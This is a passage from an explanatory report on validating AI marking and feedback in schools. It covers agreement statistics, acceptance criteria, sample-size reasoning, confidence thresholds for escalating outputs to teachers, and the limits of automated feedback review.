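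The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows it. An unneeded offer of tutoring takes a minute of the student's time. An unneeded hint can keep her from finding the mistake herself, as might have happened with the 49 of the student-history model's 111 alarms that were false. A label can last much longer. Kennise Perry, who attended Milwaukee's public schools, objected in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) that calling children "high risk" labels them before they have had a chance.

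It is less clear how much being labelled at risk harms a student's later results. *Quantifying the Effects of the 'At-Risk' Label*, a doctoral dissertation from Boston College, found no evidence that worry about confirming a negative stereotype lowered performance, though its author warns that the experimental task may have been too limited to show it. Wording probably matters too. The Staffordshire notifications pointed students to support services, and students generally found them motivating and supportive, though staff reported that one student was angry at being watched.

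Black former students in Wisconsin objected that the system labelled White pupils high-risk much less often. Perdomo and colleagues found that it could also rank a White pupil ahead of an equally at-risk non-White pupil for help. Both objections can be right, though they seem to conflict, because a group can be labelled high-risk more often than others and still less often than its actual risk would justify. Whether more labels would benefit that group depends on whether they lead to help, and Wisconsin couldn't show that they did.

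Civil-rights lawyers also objected to the use of race as an input. In *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, 2023), one of them recommends using data about whole schools where that is enough, to avoid labelling individual students. The state replied that it was studying its warning systems and considering changes. It stopped running the dropout risk system in 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

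Some groups of students can also benefit more than others. Education Week (2024) describes a Harvard study of a large American school district whose data system improved attendance, but not among low-income students. A school that checked only whether its alerts were equally accurate for every group would have missed this difference.

Struggling students whom the model misses are harder to notice than false alarms, because they never appear on a list. At the college in *Fairness Theatre*, international students had completed their programmes at high rates, so the model consistently gave them the best predicted chances of completing. An international student who is struggling may therefore get no call, and his adviser has no reason to look for him. Adjusting the model to be fairer moves some students onto the list and others off it, but the adviser still has time for only about forty.

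Wang suggests a safeguard for programming hints that doesn't rely on the model. The system would first show a student which tests her code failed, then offer a hint if her next attempt shows she is still stuck, or whenever she asks for one. A student the model wrongly rates as low-risk could then still get a hint by asking.

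## What must local testing show before review is relaxed?

Before a school stops checking each piece of AI output, it needs evidence that the AI rarely makes serious errors on work by the school's own students and treats no group of students worse than the rest. For marks, the school can adopt numerical criteria that the testing industry has used for more than a decade. Written comments have no equally established criteria, so the school has to set its own.

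### Why results from elsewhere are not enough

How well an AI marks depends heavily on the task. In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, Uto (2026) trained the same type of marking model on eight essay tasks. Its agreement with human marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), ranged from 0.65 on one task to 0.82 on another. On essays by people learning English, the same type of model averaged 0.54. Uto used a small model trained for marking. A chatbot might vary less, but a school would have to test it to find out. Risk estimates vary too, as Wang's did from lab to lab within a single course.

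A large body of published results can also cover very few tasks. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pools 890 results on how closely language models agree with human markers, all from the same ten short-answer questions for children. A geography department can't use them to predict how an AI would mark an essay on coastal defences. The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* criticises machine scoring for needing training and validation for each new question, so that "every item is its own research project", which budgets and timetables don't allow for. A chatbot can mark a new question from a rubric without special training, but its marking of that question still needs to be validated.

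On the other side, a meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found that the effect of AI on university students' learning didn't differ significantly between disciplines or model versions. But it measured learning, not how often the AI was wrong, and failing to detect a difference doesn't show there is none. Results like these can justify trying a tool, but they are a poor reason to stop checking it.

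### A local test, step by step

A department can run the test during shadow use, when no output reaches students:

1. Write down the model version, the prompt, the rubric and the results that would count as a pass. A department that chooses its criteria after seeing the results will be tempted to choose ones the AI has met.
2. Draw a random sample from the work the AI will handle. If teachers pick the examples, they may leave out the illegible, half-finished and strange ones. None of the sample should have helped to set up the AI.
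3. Have experts judge the work without seeing the AI's marks, and judge comments without knowing who wrote them.
4. Have a second expert judge the same work independently, to show how much two competent people disagree.
5. Break the results down by student group and by standard of work.
6. Compare the results with the written criteria and decide. If the AI fails and someone changes the prompt, test the new version on a new sample.

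The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* describes a large test of an engine that marks written answers in state exams. The supplier kept 15% of the human-marked answers out of the engine's training and used them to evaluate it. Human markers worked without seeing the engine's scores. The supplier also retrained the engine on answers from the live exam and tested the retrained version, because that version would produce the final marks.

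The main agreement figures in Texas exclude answers that the engine or a human flagged as blank, off topic or otherwise unusual. This is reasonable for testing whether the engine can apply the rubric, but a school that copies the method needs to test unusual answers separately, since its students will submit some.

The school should also run some of the work through the AI more than once, because output can vary between runs, as institutions in the Jisc pilot noticed. In *Toward Subtrait-Level Model Explainability in Automated Writing Evaluation* (2025), a model scored the same responses ten times, and its scores varied by less than 0.3 of a point on average. The AI should count as passing only if it passes on every run.

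### Calculating agreement on marks

The simplest measure is the share of essays on which the AI and the teacher give the same mark. It treats a near miss and a wild error alike, and it can look high by luck when most students get the same mark. QWK deals with both problems. Suppose a teacher and an AI each mark 20 essays from 1 to 3:

| | AI gives 1 | AI gives 2 | AI gives 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
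| Teacher gives 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Teacher gives 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| Teacher gives 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 4 | 12 | 4 | 20 |

*DSBench* (2024) sets out the standard formula:

QWK = 1 − (Σ w × O) ÷ (Σ w × E)

Here O is the number of essays in a cell of the table, and E is the number expected by chance, which is the row total times the column total, divided by the total number of essays. The weight w is the penalty for a disagreement and equals (i − j)² ÷ (N − 1)², where i is the teacher's mark, j is the AI's mark and N is the number of possible marks. With three possible marks, the penalty is ¼ for a gap of one and 1 for a gap of two.

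In the table, six essays have scores one mark apart and none have scores two marks apart, so the observed penalty is 6 × ¼ = 1.5. The numbers expected by chance are ten essays one mark apart and two essays two marks apart, for a penalty of 10 × ¼ + 2 × 1 = 4.5. QWK is therefore 1 − 1.5 ÷ 4.5, or 0.67.

Now suppose the AI had given one of the teacher's top essays a 1 instead of a 2. The AI and the teacher would still agree exactly on 14 of the 20 essays, but QWK would fall by 0.14, to 0.53, because it penalizes large errors more heavily. Twenty essays are far too few if changing the score of one can move the result that much.

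Suppose instead that the teacher gives 18 essays a 2, one a 1 and one a 3. An AI that gives every essay a 2 agrees with her 90% of the time, but its QWK is zero because its scores don't distinguish between the essays.

QWK can mislead as well. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) warns that it can be too high or too low when marks are badly skewed, and adds a second measure, the share of marks within one point of each other. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) objects that the size of the penalty is fixed in advance and may not match the rubric's priorities. If the line between 1 and 2 separates a fail from a pass, a gap of one mark matters more there than elsewhere. The department should look at the whole table as well as the QWK calculated from it.

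### The ETS acceptance criteria

In 2012, Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, published guidelines for automated marking in high-stakes tests. All three worked at the testing organisation ETS. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, report that the numerical criteria have been in wide use since:

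| What the test measures | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between AI and human marks | QWK of at least 0.70 | The 20 essays above just fail, at 0.67 |
| Loss compared with two humans | QWK less than 0.10 below that of two human markers | If two teachers reach 0.85, the AI needs more than 0.75 |
| Difference in average marks | Less than 0.15 standard deviations | If marks have a standard deviation of 10, less than 1.5 marks |

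The figure of 0.70 is used because, at that correlation, the AI's marks account for about half of the variation in human marks (0.70² = 0.49). Williamson and colleagues also treat the consequences for subgroups of students as essential evidence. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) describes their procedure, which starts by checking the quality of the human marks and ends with a simulation that swaps AI and human marks to see how much students' reported results would change.

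Testers now apply the same thresholds to large language models. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), for instance, treats a QWK above 0.70 as acceptable and above 0.80 as strong.

A school needs both the fixed limit and the comparison with humans. In the study that scored responses ten times, the model's QWK was only 0.2 to 0.4, but two human markers agreed about as poorly on several criteria. The comparison alone would have passed the AI on those criteria. The sensible response is to rewrite them, because nobody can tell whether the AI has applied a criterion correctly if two people can't agree on what it means.

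Human markers can disagree widely. *Automated essay scoring in Arabic* (2024) compared human markers on university exam questions. On the question where they agreed most, two markers gave the same mark to only 30% of answers. The automated system often came closer to the original marks than the second marker did. But its developers had trained it on the original markers' marks, so it may have come closer partly by reproducing those markers' habits.

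Uto points out that many tests compare the AI with the average of two human marks, then judge the result against how well the two humans agree with each other. This test is too lenient, because averaging cancels some of the humans' errors. Suppose two teachers agree at 0.50 and make independent errors of the same size. The reliability of their average is 2 × 0.50 ÷ (1 + 0.50), or 0.67. An AI as error-prone as one teacher would reach √(0.50 × 0.67) = 0.58 against that average, and a perfect AI would reach √0.67 = 0.82. Uto found almost exactly these values for the essays by English learners. An AI that scored 0.52 would appear to beat the teachers' 0.50 while being more error-prone than either of them.

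A school can avoid this problem by comparing both the AI and the second teacher with the same single teacher. If both teachers share a bias, such as favoring long essays, none of these calculations will reveal it.

Casabianca and colleagues explored another measure, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE), which estimates how well the AI predicts the average mark that many human markers would give a piece of work. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the AI does no better than giving every student the overall average. On one test item, QWK was 0.86 and the average AI and human marks hardly differed, so the AI comfortably met the usual criteria. Its PRMSE, however, was only 0.25. PRMSE has the advantage that careless human marking doesn't lower it, but it requires some work that two people have marked, and it has no generally accepted pass mark.

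The most important limit on the ETS criteria is that Williamson and colleagues wrote the specific guidelines for automated marks that complement human marks. A QWK of 0.70 may be good enough if a person also marks each essay and a third reader settles large disagreements, but it is much weaker grounds for letting the AI mark alone. In the class of 20, where QWK was just below that threshold, three in ten students got a different mark from the AI than from their teacher.

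### Checking each group of students

An AI can meet every overall criterion and still treat groups unequally, because marks that are too high for one group can cancel out marks that are too low for another. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, investigated notable gaps between machine and human marks for some demographic groups on the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions.

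The breakdown should also cover weak and strong work. The model that scored responses ten times was poor at recognising the lowest and highest levels. On seven of ten criteria, it correctly identified no more than a tenth of the responses in at least one level. A department that plans to use AI to find students who need help should be most concerned about errors at the lowest levels.

Institutions can test comments without human marking by submitting the same piece of writing with different descriptions of the student and comparing the feedback. *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback* (Tan, 2026) reports that feedback from four language models changed when researchers added information about a student's identity, learning needs or motivation. According to Education Week, for identical pieces of writing, a student labelled high-achieving got advice on counterarguments,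 while a student labelled a struggling writer got spelling corrections and a rewritten sentence.

A school can submit 20 essays to the AI twice, changing only the description of the student, and compare the comments. Some differences may be deliberate, since a teacher might want simpler language for a student who is learning English. But if the description determines whether a student gets any comments on her argument, the school should leave the description out.

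### Testing written comments

QWK compares scores on the same scale, so it can't be used on written comments. Measuring how similar the AI's wording is to a teacher's doesn't show whether the AI's comment is right. "You discuss the drawbacks of groynes" and "You don't discuss the drawbacks of groynes" share almost every word, but only one is true of Amira's essay. Two teachers could also write different comments on her essay, one about evidence and one about structure, and both be right.

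The school therefore needs people to rate the comments. Ben, who dropped a minus sign in the second line of his equation, might get any of these on a practice exercise:

| Comment | Correct? | Specific? | Gives away the solution? | Helpful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your working is clear and accurate." | No | No | No | No |
| "Check your working carefully." | Yes | No | No | A little |
| "Compare the signs in your first two lines." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
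| "Line 2 should be −2x = 6, so x = −3." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not for practice |

The school needs to rate each quality of a comment separately, because an overall rating out of five would not show why a comment failed, and a vague comment needs a different fix from one that gives away the answer. In a study of writing feedback, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University instructed the AI not to write new or revised text for students. Testing whether comments give away the answer would show whether an instruction like that works.

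Raters should first read the student's work and note its main problem. Otherwise they may approve a true comment about layout without noticing that the AI failed to mention a missing minus sign. They should then rate a mixture of AI and teacher comments without knowing which is which, and a second rater should do the same. The teachers' comments provide a comparison, since teachers make mistakes too. If 3% of the AI's comments contain a serious error, the AI is doing worse than teachers with a rate of 0% but better than teachers with a rate of 6%.

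Hiding the source of comments is hard because AI feedback can be conspicuously long, as it was in the Cambridge study, and raters could often guess which comments are the AI's. Shortening those comments would mean testing feedback that students will never receive. It is better to leave them unchanged and ask raters to guess the source of each comment. If they are nearly always right, the department should put less trust in their ratings of helpfulness, which are more subjective than their judgments of factual questions, such as whether Ben dropped a sign.

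### How many comments to check

Suppose the department decides that serious errors must affect fewer than 2% of cases. It defines a serious error as a false statement that could lead a student to make the work worse, or praise for something the student got wrong. It then checks a random sample and finds no serious errors.

Zero serious errors in 149 random cases supports a true rate below 2% at 95% confidence. If the rate were 2%, each case would have a 98% chance of being free of serious errors, so the chance that all 149 would be is 0.98¹⁴⁹, or 4.9%. At any higher rate, the chance would be smaller. With 148 cases, the chance at a 2% rate is just over 5%, so 149 is the smallest sample that works. A clean sample of 20 is compatible with a rate of almost 14%, though many teachers would find it reassuring.

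If one of the 149 cases has a serious error, the department can no longer claim a rate below 2%, only that the rate is probably below about 3.1%. It would have needed 236 cases to support the 2% claim with one error allowed.

The department can't check another 87 cases after finding the error unless it wrote that option into the plan and calculated the sample size to allow for it. Retesting the AI whenever it fails makes a bad system more likely to pass. The department also can't correct the prompt, rerun the same 149 cases and count the result as a pass, because it has now adjusted the AI to those cases.

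The test can also reject an AI that meets the limit. An AI with a true error rate of 1%, half the limit, would get through 149 cases without an error only about 22% of the time. A department that expects its AI to be that accurate should plan a larger sample that allows a few errors.

Several things can make the result weaker than it looks:

- Ten comments on one essay are not ten independent cases, because an AI that misreads the essay may get several of them wrong. It is safer to count all the feedback on one piece of work as a single case.
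- Experts miss errors. If they spot four-fifths of the serious ones, a clean sample of 149 supports a rate below 2.5%.
- A group that makes up a tenth of the students will supply about 15 of the cases. Zero errors in 15 is compatible with a rate of 18%, so the school has to sample small groups more heavily.

At ten minutes a case, one expert needs about 25 hours to check 149 cases, and a second expert doubles that. That is a lot of time for a department with one assignment and 60 students, which might as well keep reviewing everything. For a department with 5,000 pieces of work a year, it is a small share of the time saved by relaxing review. But a serious error rate just under 2% would still affect the feedback on nearly 100 of those pieces each year, and the department has to decide whether it can accept that.

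### Good feedback does not guarantee learning

Students can learn little from comments that are correct, specific and popular. The clearest warning comes from a trial of AI tutoring rather than comments on submitted work. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand pupils in maths lessons. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the pupils attended a large high school in Turkey and took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023.

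Some pupils practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, with instructions designed to protect learning. A third group had no AI. During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than without AI. When the researchers took the AI away, pupils who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm.

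A school that looked only at practice results would have judged both tools a success. Asking the pupils wouldn't have helped much either, because those who used AI were too optimistic about what they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the researchers' business school. The trial used GPT-4, but a newer model wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem, because an AI that solves more exercises correctly gives pupils even less reason to work through them on their own.

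Other experiments suggest that how students use AI matters more than whether they have it. In an experiment reported by Reyes, an economist at Middlebury College, students who had used AI to explain concepts wrote better essays a week later without it. Those who had used it to generate text wrote better essays at first, but lost the gain when they no longer had the AI. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found that a "mastery" format for maths practice helped more students get three answers right in a row, but did not by itself improve their results on a later test. Adding AI to that format produced the most encouraging later results, but these were only marginally significant and mostly concerned material the students had practised.

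AI hints can also help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on maths problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's hints and by about 2% with no hints. The difference between ChatGPT's hints and the tutors' was not statistically significant.

A school's test should include a task that students do later, on their own and without AI. If Amira improves her essay on groynes after reading the AI's comments, she may only have followed instructions, but if she weighs both sides of an argument about river dams two weeks later, she has probably learned something.

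A school deciding whether to relax review needs to know what students would lose if teachers stopped checking the AI's comments, which is a narrower question than whether AI feedback works. The school could randomly assign half the students to receive reviewed comments and half to receive unreviewed ones, then compare the two groups on the later task. The Michigan trial did not make this comparison. The school should run the comparison only on formative work, and only after the AI has passed the test for serious errors, because some students will read comments that nobody has checked.

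### Who decides, and whether vendors' evidence counts

Whether a system is ready depends on what it is for. Rotou and Rupp (2020), in *Evaluations of Automated Scoring Systems in Practice*, judge "deployability" in light of the system's purpose, the design of the test and the quality of the human marks. A supplier can measure an error rate but can't tell a school whether one serious error in 50 is acceptable on a practice essay. Teachers of the subject are best placed to judge which errors are serious. The final decision should rest with people who have the authority to say no and don't depend on the project succeeding, such as an assessment committee.

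Exam authorities often share the testing with suppliers. In Texas, the supplier tested its own engine, but it agreed with the Texas Education Agency on the rules for sending answers to human markers and gave the agency daily reports during the exam. *NAPLAN Online Automated Scoring Research Program* (Lazendic, Justus and Rabinowitz) describes a study of automated marking that Australia's assessment authority designed and led, in collaboration with the company that provided the engine. The Australian arrangement is safer to copy, because the company didn't decide what its own product would be tested for.

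Some organisations both supply the marking system and run the exam. Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis (2025), in *Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System*, evaluated a language-test provider's own marking system on 2,394 test takers. They present this as the first of several phases and ask whether the system agrees with trained examiners well enough to move to the next. This is a reasonable and modest use of a provider's own evidence.

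A school can use vendors' evidence in the same way, to decide which tools are worth testing. It should ask which model version the vendor tested, who supplied the human judgments, whether those people could see the AI's output, and whether any student work was left out of the test. If the vendor can't answer, the school should treat its claims as advertising.

Schools should give vendors' evidence more weight on differences between groups of students. A school with six students who use sign language will never have enough cases to measure their error rate, but a vendor or exam authority with tens of thousands of essays might. The school can rely on a larger study for that question if it covers the same model version and similar work. Otherwise, a teacher can keep checking the feedback those six students receive.

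## Which AI outputs go to a person, and which go straight to the student?

Under selective automation, a school usually sorts the AI's output by confidence score. Output that scores above a threshold goes straight to students, and a teacher reads the rest. Some cases should go to a teacher whatever their score, such as an essay in which a student discloses abuse. Most research on thresholds concerns marks for short answers.

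### From a score to a decision

Suppose a geography department wants an AI to mark short answers. It would take four steps:

1. The AI marks several hundred answers that teachers have already marked, and gives each mark a confidence score.
2. The department calibrates the scores. If the AI is right on only 75% of the answers it scores at 90%, the software treats a score of 90% as 75% from then on.
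3. The department chooses a threshold, such as the lowest score at which 95% of the released marks are right, and tests it on answers it has not used yet.
4. On new work, the software releases marks at or above the threshold and escalates the others.

Researchers often measure calibration by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If the AI gives 60 answers a confidence score of 90% and gets 75% of them right, the gap is 15 points. If it gives another 40 answers a score of 70% and gets 65% right, the gap is 5 points. Weighted by the share of answers in each group, the calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points, or 0.11.

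The threshold needs to be tested on new answers because it may fit the sample used to set it only by luck. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, studied general question answering, not student work. For one method, they chose a threshold that should have made 97% of the released answers correct. On new answers, 94.2% of those released were correct, so the error rate was nearly twice the planned 3%.

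### CHiL(L)Grader

Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) tested the whole procedure on short-answer marking in *CHiL(L)Grader*. They trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on answers that people had marked. For each new answer, the software calculates the probability the model gives each possible mark. It awards the most likely mark and uses that mark's probability as the confidence score.

They calibrated the scores by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw score for each mark by a number T before turning the scores into probabilities:

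P(mark g) = e^(z_g ÷ T) ÷ Σ e^(z_h ÷ T)

Here z_g is the raw score for mark g, and the sum covers all possible marks h. Suppose the raw scores for marks of 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 2 and 1. The model awards a mark of 1 with 67% confidence when T = 1 and 51% confidence when T = 2. Changing T never changes the mark, because the scores stay in the same order.

The best value of T, which corrects the model's confidence, was 0.34 for a university data mining exam and 1.8 for a set of engineering questions, so a department can't reuse another course's value. A T below 1 raises confidence, which means the model had been underconfident on the data mining exam, although Raikote and colleagues present overconfidence as the main problem.

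The paper's headline result is that the system marked 35–65% of answers automatically with a QWK of at least 0.80, which the researchers treat as expert-level agreement with human marks. The detailed results are more mixed:

| Test | Marks released | QWK of released marks |
|---|---|---|
| Data mining, after one round of corrections | 35% | 0.88 |
| Engineering, strict threshold | 45% | 0.84 |
| Engineering, loose threshold | 90% | 0.67 |
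| School science, best round | 36% | 0.76 |
| School science, worst round | 43% | 0.41 |

Only two of these results reach 0.80, and in both the system released far fewer than 65% of the marks. The best result is based on 131 answers, of which the system released 46. Confidence did separate reliable marks from unreliable ones on that exam, since the marks the system would have escalated had a QWK of only 0.54.

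The system also retrains on teachers' corrections. Raikote and colleagues simulated these using existing human marks, so the simulated teachers corrected every escalated answer perfectly and immediately. After each round, the software recalibrates on the marks it has released, which was possible in the study because the researchers had human marks for every answer. In a real course, nobody would have marked the released answers, so a department would have to mark some of them to keep the scores calibrated.

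### Ways to get a confidence score

| Method | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the AI | It states a number along with its mark | Most of the numbers are high |
| Repeated sampling | It marks the same answer several times, and the share of votes for the commonest mark is the score | It can make the same mistake every time, and each run costs money |
| A trained probe | A small added model reads the AI's internal state and predicts whether the output is right | It needs access to the AI's internals and many checked examples |
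| A second model as reviewer | It reads the student's work and judges the output | It can miss errors too |

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to estimate a model's confidence in its grading. Seven open models decided whether science answers met rubric items. Asking the models to state their own confidence worked best, with an average calibration error of 0.166. The error was 0.229 when the researchers took five samples and counted votes, and 0.235 when they used the probability the model gave to the word "yes" or "no".

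Of the stated scores and word probabilities, 86% were above 0.8. All five samples agreed 89.5% of the time. A teacher who chose a threshold of 0.8 because it sounded cautious would therefore release almost everything, although the models were right only about three-quarters of the time. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues advise basing the threshold on the scores a particular model produces.

Even with a well-chosen threshold, only about 11–20% of marks could be released in the best runs if no more than 5% of the released marks were to be wrong. These runs used open models from 2024 and 2025. A stronger current model would probably make fewer mistakes and allow a school to release more marks.

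Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, got a different ranking when they tested one model, gpt-oss-20b, on 4,562 answers to science questions. After calibration, repeated sampling had an error of 0.029, and asking the model for its confidence had an error of 0.051. The most likely reason for the difference is that Cong and colleagues first corrected every score using human marks for a tenth of the answers, while Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues compared raw scores. If so, asking is the better choice for a school with no marked answers of its own. A school that has followed step 2 can correct a badly calibrated score, so how well the score separates right marks from wrong ones matters more.

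Cong and colleagues best separated the AI's right marks from its wrong ones by combining several confidence scores with information about the students' answers. Their software groups similar answers and checks whether people gave them the same mark. If people marked near-identical answers differently, the AI's mark for a similar answer deserves less trust. Overall, 70.4% of the AI's marks were right. When the software sent the least certain 40% to people, about 90% of the remaining marks were right.

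For 1,000 answers, this would mean releasing 600 marks with about 60 errors, instead of all 1,000 with 296 errors. Teachers would review the other 400 marks and need to correct 236 of them, more than half. That is a good use of their time, but about one in ten of the released marks would still be wrong.

A school that uses repeated sampling must also decide how to turn several marks into one uncertainty score. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of doing this across 14 models and 14 questions. Entropy, which rises as the marks become more evenly spread over more values, ranked best overall. Suppose the AI marks one answer 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 and another 3, 3, 3, 2, 0. The most common mark appears three times in both, but entropy is higher for the second answer (0.95 against 0.67). However, entropy ignores the distance between marks, so 3, 3, 3, 0,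 0 scores the same as 3, 3, 3, 2, 2. A school might want to send any answer whose marks differ by two or more to a person.

More elaborate measures, which compare the AI's written reasons across runs, generally ranked lower, though they did better than vote counting in a closer analysis of Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate marker in the study. Li and colleagues found no measure that was always best, and the ranking varied most between questions. A department therefore has to test its chosen measure on its own questions, just as it tests the AI's marks.

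### Why good calibration isn't enough

Alves and Vermeersch compared a probe with simpler methods on a small model, Gemma 2, which answered 81% of their questions correctly. They asked how many answers each method could release if 95% of those had to be right:

| Method | Calibration error | Answers released at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 0.22 | 62.1% |
| Asking the AI for a score with its answer | 0.07 | 0% |
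| Having the same AI judge the answer separately | 0.07 | 0.5% |

The probe was by far the most useful of the three because it ranked right answers above wrong ones. It was also the worst calibrated, with scores that were too low, but calibration can fix that. When asked for scores, the AI gave nearly every answer one close to its overall accuracy, so its scores were well calibrated but no use for sorting answers.

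Despite this result, asking a model to judge its own answers may still be useful for student work. Gemma 2 is tiny by current standards, and a larger model may do this better. Alves and Vermeersch trained the probe on about 75,000 checked answers, far more than a department is likely to have, and suppliers of closed models don't usually give schools access to the internal states that a probe needs. A version that used only the text released 9–23% of answers.

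Probes are also much less useful on unfamiliar material. On six new sets of questions, the probe could release only 20.7% of answers at 95% accuracy, even after the researchers chose a new threshold for those questions. A school that trained a probe on essays about coasts would have to test it again before using it on essays about cities.

### Screening written feedback

A comment is harder to score than a mark because it can contain several statements, and only one of them may be false. *DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a second model to review the whole comment before it is released. This model takes in the assignment, the student's work and the AI feedback, then rates the feedback on 16 points. Six cover content, such as whether the comment is specific, and seven cover the kind of help it gives, such as whether it explains what to do next. The other three cover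 false statements, which can be misreadings of the student's work, contradictions within the comment or factual errors.

If the feedback fails review, the system can request a new draft or choose the best of several. The comment telling Amira to discuss the drawbacks of groynes is based on a misreading of her essay, so a perfect reviewer would stop it.

To see how well human reviewers work, three researchers labelled AI feedback on 200 model-written computing assignments that imitated real ones. After training on 100 of the labelled examples, GPT-4.1 matched the human labels 79.8% of the time. The researchers had averaged 78.3% agreement in an earlier exercise on 16 pieces of feedback.

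The model did much worse than people at labeling false statements. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.36 on Cohen's kappa, a version of QWK that treats all disagreements alike, while the human coders averaged 0.70. The best model, OpenAI's o3-pro without extra training, scored 0.43. Even that score may be too high, because the coders could look at labels from o3 and o3-pro while choosing their own.

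The reviewer's performance also depended on how the researchers set it up. Without training, models agreed with people about content quality barely more than by chance. When Qian and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a smaller set of labels with written explanations, it got worse at spotting false statements.

For these reasons, Qian and colleagues call automated review a "safeguard rather than … a guarantee". Its results depend on the rubric, the human-labelled examples and the choice of model. They recommend that people set the quality thresholds, audit the feedback periodically and write clear escalation rules. They tested the reviewer offline, so there is no evidence yet on whether students learn more from the feedback it passes.

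Asking for new drafts doesn't remove the errors the reviewer misses. Suppose 20 of every 100 drafts contain a false statement, and the reviewer catches half of them and never rejects a good draft. It passes 80 good drafts and 10 bad ones, and the system rewrites the other 10. If the new drafts are as error-prone as the old ones, about 11% of the feedback students finally receive will contain a false statement. That share will be higher if something in the assignment caused the error, because the new draft may well repeat it.

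### Choosing how strict to be

A stricter threshold releases fewer errors but costs more reviews. In this invented example, a department has 1,000 AI outputs to sort:

| Threshold | Released | Wrong among those released | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 600 | 18 (3%) | 400 |
| Loose | 850 | 68 (8%) | 150 |

The loose threshold saves 250 reviews and lets through 50 more errors. Its error rate is 8%, but the extra 250 outputs have an error rate of 20%. The department should base its choice on the 20% figure, because the two thresholds differ only in how they treat those outputs.

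Whether they are worth reviewing depends on what a review costs and what it achieves. A person should review an output when:

error probability × catch rate × cost of an error > cost of a review

The catch rate is the share of errors that reviewers notice and correct, which a department can estimate by planting errors. Suppose a review takes 4 minutes, and an error that reaches a student wastes 60 minutes of the student's and teacher's time. If reviewers catch every error, they should review any output whose chance of being wrong is above 4 ÷ 60, or 6.7%. If the AI's confidence scores are calibrated, outputs with confidence above 93.3% would then go straight to the student. If reviewers catch only half the errors, they should review an output only when its chance of being wrong is above 4 ÷ (0.5 × 60), or 13.3%.

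The extra 250 outputs are above both cut-offs, so the strict threshold is better. Reviewing them takes 1,000 minutes and saves 3,000 if reviewers catch all 50 errors, or 1,500 if they catch half.

A department with careless reviewers should review less because each review prevents fewer errors, even though those errors do just as much harm. It might do better to improve its reviewing, perhaps by giving each teacher fewer drafts, than to accept the higher cut-off.

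The rule also assumes that reviewers never make correct output wrong, but the tutors in Chen and colleagues' study often did. Suppose reviewers catch half the errors but also spoil 5% of correct outputs, and each error they introduce also counts as 60 minutes lost. The cut-off rises to about 21%, and reviewing the extra 250 outputs is no longer quite worthwhile.

The rule suits formative work much better than summative work, because a department can roughly estimate the harm of a misleading comment on a draft in minutes, but can't sensibly do so for a wrong mark that loses a student a university place. Even for formative work, the rule may send most output to a teacher. Few marks from the models that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested would have met the 6.7% cut-off for release.

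### Cases that go to a person whatever the score

A confidence score estimates whether the AI's output is right. It doesn't show whether a student is in danger, whether she disputes the result or how much depends on a single mark, so an institution needs separate rules for sending such cases to a person.

A student may disclose abuse in a well-written essay that an AI can mark accurately and with high confidence. In *Neural network approach to classifying alarming student responses to online assessment*, Ormerod and Harris (2018) point out that marking engines aren't designed to deal with such answers. They built a separate detector that passes the most worrying answers to a team of reviewers. *Using Language Models to Detect Alarming Student Responses* (2023) describes a later system that looks for signs of self-harm, violence, abuse and serious requests for help. It splits each answer into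 fragments and checks them one by one, so a single sentence can trigger a review.

Both systems send a fixed percentage of all answers to reviewers, based on how many the team can read. This keeps the workload predictable, but when more students than usual are in trouble, some could fall below the cut-off. A school that could find extra reviewers at short notice would do better to send them every answer above a fixed level of concern, however many there are.

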